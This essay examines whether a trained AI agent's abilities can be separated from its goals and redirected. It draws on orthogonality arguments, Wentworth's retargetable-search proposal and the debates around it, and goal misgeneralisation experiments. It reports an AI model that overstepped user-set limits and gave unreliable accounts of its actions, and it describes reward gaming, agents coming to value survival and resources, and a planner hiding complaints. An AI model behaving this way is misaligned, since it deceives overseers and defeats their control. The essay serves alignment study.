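# Can an AI agent's abilities be separated from its goals and put to other uses?

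## What it means for an ability to be tied to a goal

An AI agent is a computer system that takes many actions in a row to achieve a goal, such as winning a game, repairing a program or booking a flight. Engineers usually train the system towards a goal instead of writing its abilities by hand. During training it acquires planning methods, knowledge of the world, skills and habits, which together make up the agent's machinery. Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery would still be useful for a different goal.

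On one view, an agent's abilities are largely general tools. An agent that can plan its way to a bad outcome could also plan its way to a good one, so whoever controls it might change its goal or extract the planner without the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states this idea most plainly in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he writes that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". On the other view, an agent's purpose and history have shaped its abilities so thoroughly that extracting them would be harder than building new ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues this about living things, describing their intelligence as "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Much of the dispute is over whether abilities learned for one need can serve another. An organism's needs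 may well determine what it learns, but what it learns could still be useful for other needs. For example, someone who learned the streets around a hospital during a relative's illness can use that knowledge later to find a restaurant.

The answer matters to anyone who has a capable agent with the wrong goal. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, and its accounts of what it had done were less reliable. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later GPT-6 models and apply new training that rewards correct behaviour. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and post-training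 then turns it into an assistant or an agent. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

This case is weak evidence for the general-tools view. A base model has not yet been trained to act as an agent, so the decision to keep it doesn't show whether the skills Astra gained as an agent could have been used for better behaviour. OpenAI also hadn't found the root cause when it cancelled the release, so even the claim that Astra had the wrong goal is a guess.

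### Reward, policy and goal

Most current agents run on a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input (an image, a web page, a line of text) into an output. In reinforcement learning, the network outputs actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network's rule for selecting an action in each situation is called the agent's policy.

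An agent's goal is the outcome that organises its behaviour, and this may differ from what was rewarded during training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, which does not ensure that the finished agent will pursue reward in situations unlike those of its training. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scenario, which he calls implausibly specific, where agents are rewarded for completing tasks and come to value staying alive, gathering resources and forming coalitions with other AIs, because these things accompanied success during training.

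The reward itself can also cause problems. Turner mentions an agent that learned to die on purpose before entering a video-game level where points were harder to score at first. Whatever its designers wanted, the agent had evidently learned a good deal about the game, and someone trying to reuse its abilities would want to keep that knowledge.

### Directions and maps

Suppose an agent in a town with 1,000 junctions and 1,500 two-way streets has to reach the railway station from any junction. It can do this without further thought if it has a list of which street to take next from each of the other 999 junctions. The list is a bare policy, which maps each situation to an action. If the agent had to reach every junction from every other one, it would need 999 entries for each of 1,000 destinations, or 999,000 in all.

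The alternative is a map and a method for finding routes on it. The map has 1,500 entries, one for each street, and each entry names the junctions at the street's two ends. A simple route-finding method marks the destination 0, its neighbouring junctions 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until every junction in the town has a number. The agent then always walks to a junction with a lower number. The method takes a few lines to write down and is the same for every destination. In AI terms, the map is a world model, the part of an agent that predicts the results of its actions.

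Directions to one destination take 999 entries, while the map takes 1,500. With two destinations, the directions take 1,998 entries, so the map is smaller, and directions to all 1,000 destinations take 666 times as many entries as the map. Entries are a crude unit, however. If no junction has more than four streets, picking the next street takes only two bits, while naming the two ends of a street takes about twenty. Measured in bits, the map is smaller only from the sixteenth destination. Either way, the map becomes smaller after a small fraction of the 1,000 destinations, though it requires working out a route at every use.

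An agent that has only ever needed to reach the station could have stored either a map or a set of directions. If both give the shortest routes, someone who watches it walk to the station all year may never find out which it has. The difference shows as soon as the agent is asked to go to the hospital instead. An agent with the map needs only the new destination, while one with the directions will still take the shortest route to the station.

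### Reuse as a matter of degree

Few real cases are that clean, so it helps to treat reuse as a saving. Let $C_{\text{scratch}}$ be the cost of building machinery for the new goal from nothing and $C_{\text{reuse}}$ the cost of getting there from the old machinery. The repurposability of the old machinery is then the share of the cost that it saves:

$$R = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{reuse}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}$$

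Machinery is repurposable when it can be adapted to a new goal with far less work than building from scratch, which means $R$ is close to 1. When $R$ is 0, the old agent is no help. $R$ is meant for explanation, and nobody can measure it in a trained network, but the town example still shows how it behaves.

Suppose the salvager has the 999 directions to the station and wants people to reach the hospital, which lies twenty streets from the station along the listed route. Because the streets are two-way, she can reverse that stretch by rewriting twenty entries. The other 979 can stay, since they still bring a walker to some point on the stretch, and the new entries lead from there to the hospital. If we measure work by the number of entries written, $R$ is 979/999, or about 0.98. The routes may now be longer than necessary. If she insists on the shortest ones, she needs the whole map. The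 old list covers 999 different streets, so she must survey the remaining 501, and $R$ falls to about 0.67. If she wants a bus timetable, the list saves her nothing. $R$ therefore depends on both the old machinery and the new goal, and anyone who calls an ability "general" should say which new goals they mean. It also depends on the resources needed to start over, since easier training makes the same old agent less worth salvaging.

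$R$ can also be negative. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the old entries are right for the new goal, and checking an entry takes $c$ times as much work as writing one. Working from the old list then takes $c + (1 - f)$ units of work per entry instead of 1, so $R = f - c$. If one entry in ten is right and checking an entry takes half as much work as writing one, $R$ is −0.4, which means using the old list takes 40% more work than starting over. On the strongest version of the sceptical view, $R$ is negative for capable agents because their old habits are mostly wrong for the new purpose, and finding the good ones takes more work than training again.

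### Two ways of resisting reuse

The salvager did well with her list because she could read it and change one line at a time. If the same directions had existed only as a walker's habits, she would have had no lines to edit. Machinery can be hard to reuse for two separate reasons. It is goal-specific if it is useful for the goal it was built for but of little use for others. It is agent-specific if it works only inside the agent that has it, because it depends on that agent's other parts and internal representations. Machinery with either property, or both, is idiosyncratic.

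| | Works outside the agent | Agent-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Serves many goals | Published route-finding code | A person's general planning ability |
| Goal-specific | A chess endgame table | A commuter's habitual route |

An ability can be tied to one goal, to the agent that has it, to both, or to neither. Route-finding code from a public software library is tied to neither, since it runs on anyone's computer and accepts any destination. A person's ability to plan works for weddings and burglaries alike, but nobody can take it out of her head and install it in someone else's. Any chess program can use an endgame table, which lists the result of perfect play for every position with a handful of pieces, but the table helps only with those endgames. A commuter's route is tied to both her goal and her, because it leads to her office and consists of cues that mean something only to her, such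 as the turning after the bakery.

There are three ways to use an agent that has the wrong goal. Redirecting means changing what the agent pursues while leaving it whole. Lifting out means removing a component and running it in another system. Reading off means learning what the agent knows without running it as an agent. How difficult each of these is varies across the four examples.

| | Redirecting | Lifting out | Reading off |
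|---|---|---|---|
| Route-finding code | Open | Open | Open |
| General planning ability | Open | Blocked | Hard: nobody can write it out |
| Chess endgame table | Blocked outside chess | Open, for chess only | Open |
| Habitual route | Blocked | Blocked | Hard, and there is little to learn |

Goal-specific machinery blocks redirecting, because a new aim leaves the agent with skills that do not serve it. Agent-specific machinery blocks lifting out and leaves redirecting alone, since a redirected agent keeps all its parts together. A critic who shows that an agent's planner is hopelessly entangled with its memory and its perception has therefore made a good case against transplanting the planner and no case at all against giving the whole agent a new aim. (Redirecting still requires some handle on the aim, which is a further condition.)

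Of the three, reading off depends least on the agent's goal, because the same fact can serve different goals. A parent who wants to lose to a child can look up losing moves in the same endgame table that other players use to win. Reading off is harder when the knowledge exists only in a form that the agent's own parts can use, because it must first be translated.

A single agent will usually have machinery in several cells. For example, a walker with a good map may also use a heuristic, a rule of thumb for where to search first. The heuristic "try the downhill street" works well when the walker is going to the river. If the destination changes to the church on the hill, the map is as useful as before, but the heuristic sends the search the wrong way.

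### Which agents can exist, and which come apart

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some weak exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

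Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment theorist, splits the claim into a weak and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. He imagines aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield and which plan would yield a lot. He concludes that some possible agent pursues paperclips, which is the weak form of the claim. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. The claim excludes goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

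People disagree about how efficient the paperclip agent has to be. In the discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky proposes counting the thesis as true if such an agent could reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with equal resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had read the claim as requiring full parity in the limit, and thought 99% confidence was far too high even under a looser standard. Other critics doubt the strong form because greater intelligence may change the concepts an agent uses to frame its goals.

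Both forms concern which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist. Even if both are true, the salvager still doesn't know whether she can separate the abilities of the agent in front of her from its goals. Consider the 1,000 possible lists of directions in the town, one for each destination, all equally long and equally effective. Competence and destination vary freely across the collection, but no list has a goal slot, a distinct place that represents the destination and where someone could write in a different one. Conversely, even if some goals were impossible for highly intelligent minds, it might still be easy to move an existing agent between the goals that remain.

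Yudkowsky and Bostrom both acknowledge limits to the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that "Particular agent architectures may not be Orthogonal", giving the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible, but that giving a superintelligent agent that goal may not be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that arguments like Bostrom's show only that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more useful conclusion for trained systems, which is that successfully training a very capable reasoner doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.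 This is a reason to expect that someone will one day have a capable agent with the wrong goal, but it doesn't settle whether the agent is worth salvaging.

The word "retargetable" invites a similar confusion. Turner and Tadepalli use it for a decision procedure whose choices shift when its parameters change places. In their example the video-game character Pac-Man can end in one of three ways: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in all six possible orders. Death is the best ending in two of the orders, and some form of survival is best in the other four. More formally, let $f(X \mid \theta)$ measure how strongly a procedure with parameter $\theta$ favours a set of outcomes $X$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one rearrangement $\phi$ that turns every parameter favouring $A$ into one favouring $B$:

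$$f(B \mid \theta) < f(A \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

From this they prove that, among the rearrangements of any given parameter, at least as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. If there are $n$ suitable rearrangements and no two lead to the same parameter, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. The definition depends only on outcomes, not on how they are produced. A procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random therefore meets the definition, because it favours survival for every parameter.

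"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" locates retargetability in training rather than in the trained agent: "Retargetability is a property of the policy training process". Developers can change a parameter of training, such as the reward function, to produce agents with different goals, but each finished agent may still be able to pursue only one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed redirecting a finished agent by giving its internal planning process a new target. This would require the agent itself to contain a planning process that can work toward different goals.

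## Planning methods that accept any goal

Wentworth expects training to produce such a process, and his argument starts with an example of human planning. *What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the job of a man called Benito, who over a couple of years had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and ship books abroad by Christmas. Benito did most of these tasks only once and still did them decently. He can't have had a routine ready for each, so Wentworth infers that people have some general ability to turn goals into plans.

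He calls this ability general-purpose search, or retargetable search, because it takes any of a wide range of goals as input and returns a plan. It doesn't have to handle every problem, since no efficient method could. It covers only planning, which is separate from the abilities to gather information and carry out the plan.

People rarely plan by listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, but Wentworth found that many people who doubted his proposal took "search" to mean this. Someone with a full diary and a dozen grocery shops in town first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where she will be. When she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day. She never compares whole shopping trips. She starts with the tightest constraint, her time, which rules out many plans at once.

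### Finding a way through a maze

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard route-finding algorithm that also avoids comparing whole plans. Suppose the exit of a maze is 8 metres due west of the start, behind a wall. Three corridors leave the start, running 3 metres west to junction A, 6 metres north to B, and 7 metres east to C. The only way on from A is 12 metres south to D. A corridor runs 8 metres west from B to E, and another runs 6 metres south from E to the exit. More corridors lead on from C and D.

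A* gives each junction $n$ a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ estimates the distance still to go. In this maze the estimate is the straight-line distance to the exit. The algorithm keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and repeatedly opens the one with the lowest score, adding that junction's neighbours to the list.

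| Junction opened | Junctions added, with $g + h = f$ |
|---|---|
| Start | A: 3 + 5 = 8; B: 6 + 10 = 16; C: 7 + 15 = 22 |
| A | D: 15 + 13 = 28 |
| B | E: 14 + 6 = 20 |
| E | Exit: 20 + 0 = 20 |

The exit now has the lowest score on the list, so the algorithm stops with a route of 20 metres. It tried A early because A is close to the exit, and dropped it when the only way on led south. It never opened C or D because any route through C is at least 22 metres long and any route through D at least 28. If $h$ were 0 everywhere, the algorithm would open junctions in order of their distance from the start, and would open both C and D before reaching the exit.

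This reasoning works only if $h$ never exceeds the true remaining distance. One way to get such an estimate is problem relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem with some of the constraints left out. A walker in the maze has to move continuously through space and can't cross walls. If we ignore the walls, the shortest route from any junction is a straight line, and Pythagoras gives its length. B is 8 metres east and 6 metres north of the exit, so $h(B) = \sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$. Ignoring the walls adds routes and takes none away. If $W$ is the set of routes that respect the walls and $W'$ the set of all routes, then $W \subseteq W'$ and

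$$h(n) = \min_{p \in W'} |p| \;\le\; \min_{p \in W} |p|$$

so the estimate can't be too high. Leaving out fewer constraints gives a sharper estimate. Someone who ignores the walls but keeps the rule that corridors run only north–south or east–west gets 8 + 6 = 14 for B, which happens to be the true distance.

Now suppose the walker wants to reach D instead. The program needs only the coordinates of D. The scores come to 15 for A, about 24 for B and about 23 for C, so it opens A and finds D at once. Every value of $h$ has changed, but the rule for calculating them is the same. A program that had stored only the old values would try B, E, the old exit and C before it got to D. Whether a heuristic still works for a new goal can therefore depend on whether the agent has kept the rule or only the old values.

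### Why training might produce one

Wentworth argues that planning creates new goals. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner first looks for a route to San Francisco or Sacramento, and each of those is a route-finding problem of its own. The easiest way to solve them is to run the same planner again with a different destination, which wouldn't work if the planner accepted only Seattle. So even an agent with a single final goal has a reason to have a planner that works for other goals. This is the most useful step in the argument for anyone hoping to reuse an agent's abilities.

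Wentworth next argues that a general planner's small size makes training more likely to find it. Suppose a network has $N$ adjustable numbers, each with $k$ possible values, and a solution to the training tasks depends on only $m$ of them. The others can take any value, so $k^{N-m}$ settings of the network implement that solution. A rival solution that needs 20 more numbers has $k^{20}$ times fewer settings, which is about a million times fewer even when $k$ is 2. If training is more likely to find a solution that many settings implement, it will tend to find compact ones. One general planner can be more compact than a hundred special ones. As with the map of the town, this advantage appears only when there are enough different tasks, and Wentworth assumes that the agent meets a wide variety of problems in training.

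Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training doesn't select for inner search, disputed the size argument in a comment on Wentworth's post. He argued that networks generalise because standard training methods keep their numbers small in magnitude, which is different from having a short description. He also pointed to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If most of a large model's numbers were free to vary, a model 10 to 100 times smaller should match GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. In practice, he wrote, performance dropped badly when models were shrunk by more than a factor of about two.

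Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is a lot of freedom, and that the free directions may be combinations of many numbers, in which case nobody can simply delete the spare ones. He also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that small magnitudes and short descriptions may be nearly the same thing, since networks with fewer independent features seem to occupy larger regions of the space of settings. Vendrov said that a proof of this would matter a great deal to his view. The size argument therefore describes a plausible tendency, but its strength is unknown.

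Vendrov accepted more of the argument from subproblems, but only for networks that can loop over their own results. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, makes a fixed number of passes for each word it produces. Vendrov's restriction probably matters less now that language models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back before answering, which gives them a kind of loop.

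Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that agents in the real world keep meeting new situations, for which they can't have memorised a response. If failure in those situations is fatal, only agents with some general way of solving problems survive. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this argument. It assumes that training keeps producing new situations, but it doesn't depend on how compact the solution is.

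### Rules of thumb that outlast a goal

A general planner needs heuristics to be fast. If those heuristics served only one goal, an agent given a new goal could still plan but would lose most of its speed. Wentworth thinks useful heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, looking for free time first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday, but it helps little when someone's calendar is empty. Similarly, straight-line distance is useful for planning most road trips, whatever the start and destination.

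He gives two explanations. The first is that the same few stable constraints in an environment, such as the laws of physics or a shortage of money, tend to get in the way of many different goals. Relaxing those constraints gives heuristics that serve all those goals. The second is that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities, with the remaining detail lost in noise. Planners with very different aims will therefore try to influence the same quantities.

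These examples support the claim only for goals of a similar type. Leon Lang, summarising the argument in the comments, restricted it to such goals, for example reaching some city or fitting some activity into the week. Wentworth himself notes that straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate. It doesn't help in the maze either if the walker wants to avoid the guards and doesn't care how far she walks. She could still use relaxation to get a new heuristic, perhaps by pretending that the guards stand still, but someone or something has to choose what to ignore, and a general planner would need to be good at that choice too.

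### "Just Retarget the Search"

Wentworth had already proposed a use for such a planner five days before he published this defence of it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) he asks what people could do if they had excellent interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing. His answer, "Just Retarget the Search", is a plan for redirecting an agent in three steps:

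1. Find the agent's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
2. Find its retargetable search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The plan assumes that the agent contains a retargetable search and has a usable concept of the new target. Wentworth bases the second assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners end up with roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise how parts of the world affect each other.

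If both assumptions hold, he says, the plan eliminates the inner alignment problem, which is the problem of making an agent actually pursue the goal its developers intended. The developers would still have to decide what that goal should be. He doesn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that people would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still only partly formed, so that a misaligned agent never acts.

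Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail, but adds that an agent without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. Yet an agent with skills well suited to a single goal could still do a great deal of harm, and its owner would find little in it worth reusing. Wentworth has kept the plan anyway. *The Plan* (2023), his statement of research strategy for that year, still calls for people to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and then retarget the search.

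### Who does the work, the search or the proposer?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, called the plan an interesting baseline in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, but doubted that the AI systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. He regards the idea that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also thinks search takes too much computation. A system that can perform $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating those plans, and changing how it chooses among them may achieve little.

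How much this objection limits a redirected agent depends on whether the agent's proposals change along with its goal. Suppose the quality of the plans it proposes follows a normal curve. On average, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million about 4.9. That is a large gain if the proposals are already roughly suited to the new goal. But if the agent has learned to propose only plans that suit its old goal, and a typical one scores ten standard deviations below what the new goal requires, the best of a million will still fall about five short.

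Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to have brute-force listing in mind, and that relaxation creates new heuristics automatically. Shah said that his worry applied to A* too, because its heuristics are specific to the setting and the goal, and he expects them to become more specialised as systems get more powerful. In the maze, Wentworth is right that one rule produces good estimates for every destination. But Shah can answer that an agent that always walks to the same exit has no reason to keep the rule if a list of numbers is quicker to use.

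Since then, OpenAI's o-series and later reasoning models have shown that developers will pay for much more computation when it improves the answers. Some readers thought this undercut Shah's argument about cost. He replied that getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could swap out. He accepted that near-future systems will be easy to retarget by changing the prompt, the text that gives a model its task. If that were still true of superintelligent systems, he said, it would mean that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. But a salvager would be dealing with an agent that had already stopped following its prompt, so changing the prompt would not help.

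### The outermost call

To find out what Wentworth had in mind, Shah described two possible agents. The first is entirely an A* search that always plans towards one fixed goal. Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill this agent with shortcuts for that goal. The second has a search subroutine. Another part of the agent picks useful subgoals, passes them to the subroutine and acts on the plans it returns. This search does accept many goals, but the part that picks the subgoals has most of the influence, and it isn't obvious how to retarget that part.

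Shah also considered removing the subroutine and using it elsewhere, which would be a case of lifting out. Whoever reused it would have to supply heuristics by hand, unless the part that designs them could also be cleanly separated.

Wentworth said that he had roughly the agent with the subroutine in mind, except that he expects the search itself to play a large part in choosing subgoals. Shah then asked whether the plan was to replace whatever sets the goals with a fixed concept. He also asked why, if an agent could still function after that, training hadn't already done the same thing with the concept of reward.

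Wentworth replied that he would retarget only the search's "outermost call", the one that starts the others, and let the search go on setting its own subgoals. A planner on its way to Seattle, for example, calls itself to get to Sacramento and again to find petrol. Changing all of those targets to Portland would leave the car without fuel. Shah accepted this as a plausible design that a network could learn, and said he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training, with search in a minor role.

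The argument from subproblems explains why a planner would accept many goals, but not why a single goal should start the whole process. The searches for subproblems need a common format because there are so many of them. But either one stored goal or many separate urges could start the first search, with each urge setting off a search when something triggers it. An agent with separate urges would have an excellent retargetable search but no single slot that holds its goal.

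They also disagreed about people. Shah asked whether someone who fully understood the brain and could edit it would be able to retarget an adult human, and he expected not. Wentworth said basically yes, since people take on new tasks all the time. But he thought the result would be very unlike a normal person, because it would pursue one fixed target single-mindedly, while most people live largely by habit and aren't sure what goals to plan for.

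Benito's job supports only part of this. It shows that a person can plan for all sorts of goals that someone else has chosen. But Benito presumably found those thirteen people somewhere to live for reasons of his own, such as his salary or because he believed in the work. His employer gave him a goal without changing the final goal it served. Giving people tasks is therefore good evidence that human planning is general, but it does little to show that anyone could replace a person's final goals.

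### Stockfish and the pawns

The alignment researcher Mark Xu offered a test case in the same discussion. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, combines a search with many aids that help it win. Xu asks what would be left if it had to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Every game would score eight on that goal, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. Xu clearly meant something harder, and the slip doesn't affect his argument. Suppose instead that Stockfish must keep as many of its own pawns as possible on the board after forty moves, and scores nothing if the game ends sooner.

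The code for the rules of movement carries over untouched, because bishops move the same way whatever the player wants.

Most of the tree search carries over too. Stockfish looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, and drops a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. This shortcut assumes that the two players want opposite things. If Stockfish's goal were to keep its pawns, the shortcut would still work against an opponent trying to capture them, but against an opponent trying to win, Stockfish would have to predict what that player will do. Some improvements to the search don't depend on the goal, so they would help a pawn-keeping Stockfish as much as the present one. For example, *Syzygy tablebases*, part of Stockfish's documentation, reports that letting the program use memory in larger blocks typically increases the number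 of positions it searches per second by 5–10%.

The settings inside the search, however, are tuned for a particular goal. Stockfish uses numerical thresholds to set how deeply it examines each move, and Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains how developers tune such numbers. They vary a number slightly, play a pair of games, shift the number in the direction that did better, and repeat with smaller and smaller variations. The variation has to be large enough to produce a measurable difference in Elo, a rating calculated from game results, so the process selects settings for winning games. Developers could tune for pawns instead by scoring the games differently, but they would have to play the games again.

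The evaluation function, a small neural network that scores positions at the end of each line of search, would lose more of its usefulness. According to the Stockfish documentation, a score of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, although the units are still called pawns, and the network's scores depend much less on material than those of older evaluations did. A function that counts pawns takes one line of code and is exactly right at move forty, but at move fifteen it gives little idea of which pawns will be captured later. A network that could predict this would need training on games in which a player was trying to keep pawns. What the present network has learned about attack and defence might shorten that training, but the example doesn't show by how much.

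Xu's most extreme case is the endgame tables, which he says would probably need recomputing from scratch. The old tables would still have minor uses, such as predicting an opponent who plays to win or avoiding an early checkmate. The program that built them by working backwards from finished games could also build the new ones, but it would have to do the full computation again.

The parts of Stockfish that survive a change of goal are mostly those that programmers wrote by hand, while most of what is lost came from training, tuning or long computation. That is a bad sign for reusing a neural network's abilities, since training produced all of them. But Stockfish is a one-sided test of Wentworth's idea, because it has only ever had one goal and its search doesn't set itself subgoals and then plan for them. Its evaluation therefore never had to accept different targets, which makes it a good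 model of only the first of Shah's two agents.

### How much efficiency is at stake

Xu concludes from Stockfish that, on a fixed budget of computation, the best methods for any one objective can't be generally retargetable. When another commenter asked whether trained AIs would be the best possible, Xu said no, but he expected strong pressure towards specialisation. He also expects the gains from specialised heuristics to multiply. If a redirected agent loses three heuristics that each cut its work by a factor of ten, it becomes a thousand times slower, and a general method may then be unable to compete.

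He uses sorting as his example. Shuffling ten cards at random until they happen to fall in order takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average, while quicksort, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits a list into smaller and larger items, takes about 24 comparisons. But the example undermines his argument, because quicksort can arrange the same list by price, date or colour, depending on the rule the user supplies for comparing two items. Its advantage comes entirely from the structure of sorting problems, not from what the user wants to sort by. As Wentworth predicts about heuristics, a method can be highly specialised for a kind of problem and still accept any goal within it.

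Another commenter agreed that narrow systems will beat general ones at narrow tasks, but thought that most of the danger will come from general systems. Someone else argued that an AI capable enough to matter must have methods that work well beyond its training tasks. Xu answered that general ability can still be very uneven. People are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and better at pursuing status than at making large cubes of iron. They also build special tools for jobs they do badly themselves, and he expects AIs to do the same. If an agent were then redirected towards human values, its best tools might all serve other goals that are easier to measure.

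By this stage they were arguing about competition. The commenter who had stressed generality accepted that a redirected AI would be worse at its new goal than at its old one, but didn't expect this to matter much. In the commenter's view, people who could redirect one AI could probably redirect all the important ones, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu thought that even moderate competition would make the loss of ability serious. He compared the situation to competing with only support vector machines, an older and weaker kind of machine learning, against a rival who can train deep networks.

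Neither of them had measurements, and how much the lost speed matters depends on the job. An agent that has to outbid or outfight unmodified rivals needs nearly all of its old efficiency, but one designing a vaccine without competitors could be a hundred times slower than a specialist and still be well worth having. The salvager could also train the agent further to restore its speed. Xu expects that finding heuristics for the new goal would take a whole separate learning process. If heuristics accounted for most of the original training, redirecting the agent saves little and $R$ is close to 0. If most of the training went into the world model and the ability to devise heuristics, $R$ could be high even for an agent that is slow at first with the new goal.

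### Writing the target in the agent's own terms

A* can easily be given a new target because the destination uses the same coordinates as the map, but "what the user intends" has no coordinates. Wentworth admits that the first step of his plan is probably more like writing out the target in the agent's internal language than finding a ready-made concept. He guesses that user intention will be easier to express in that language than human values, and says it will take a lot of experimentation to find out which targets can be expressed.

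Even a concept that looks right may be too coarse, because an agent doesn't need to learn a concept more precisely than its training requires. Suppose a customer-service agent has a concept that is active whenever customers are satisfied. In training, satisfied customers were always the ones who made no complaint, so the concept may not distinguish being satisfied from not complaining. The concept works well for predicting what customers will do next, but it is dangerous as a target for a strong planner, because one of the easiest ways to have no complaints is to hide the complaints form. A planner searches for extreme cases, where a rough concept is most likely to differ from the thing it stands for.

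The concept can also change after someone has aimed the search at it. If the agent later learns to tell satisfied customers from silent ones, the old concept could come to represent either group, and whoever set the target may not be able to control which. Wentworth therefore wants an agent that handles such changes well. Retargeting throughout training would give people a chance to correct the target as the concepts became sharper, but it would have to be done while the agent was being built, so it wouldn't help someone who has only the finished agent.

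All of this depends on people being able to find the search. Shah prefers alignment methods that benefit even from weak interpretability tools, and points out that Wentworth's plan does not. A weak tool might show that an agent is thinking about dangerous chemicals, which is enough to raise the alarm but not to rewire the agent's planner. The essay *Searching for Search* adds that researchers know little about which algorithms networks learn, and that possible search algorithms vary much more than the familiar examples suggest, so a planner inside a trained network may look nothing like A*.

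## What has been found inside trained planning agents

Wentworth and Shah mostly argue about systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already look for a planner inside small game-playing networks. Games suit this work because anyone can see what the agent is heading for. Experimenters can change the network's internal numbers and watch whether the agent heads somewhere else.

### Skill without the coin

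Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In training, it was always against a wall at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

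They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. To tell this apart from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

One explanation of an agent's behaviour is that it is pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is running some policy $d$ that aims at nothing. The weights $\eta$ reflect how plausible each $R$ or $d$ was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises if its reward is low and the probability under the goal-seeking explanation, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is on average higher than the probability under the other. In a small grid world, a path that led neatly to the goal's old position was millions of times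 more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had only a 7% chance of being a goal-seeker.

The test depends only on behaviour, so the list of 999 directions to the station would pass it easily. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent plans.

An agent in CoinRun can also get the coin without seeking it, because the coin often lies in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

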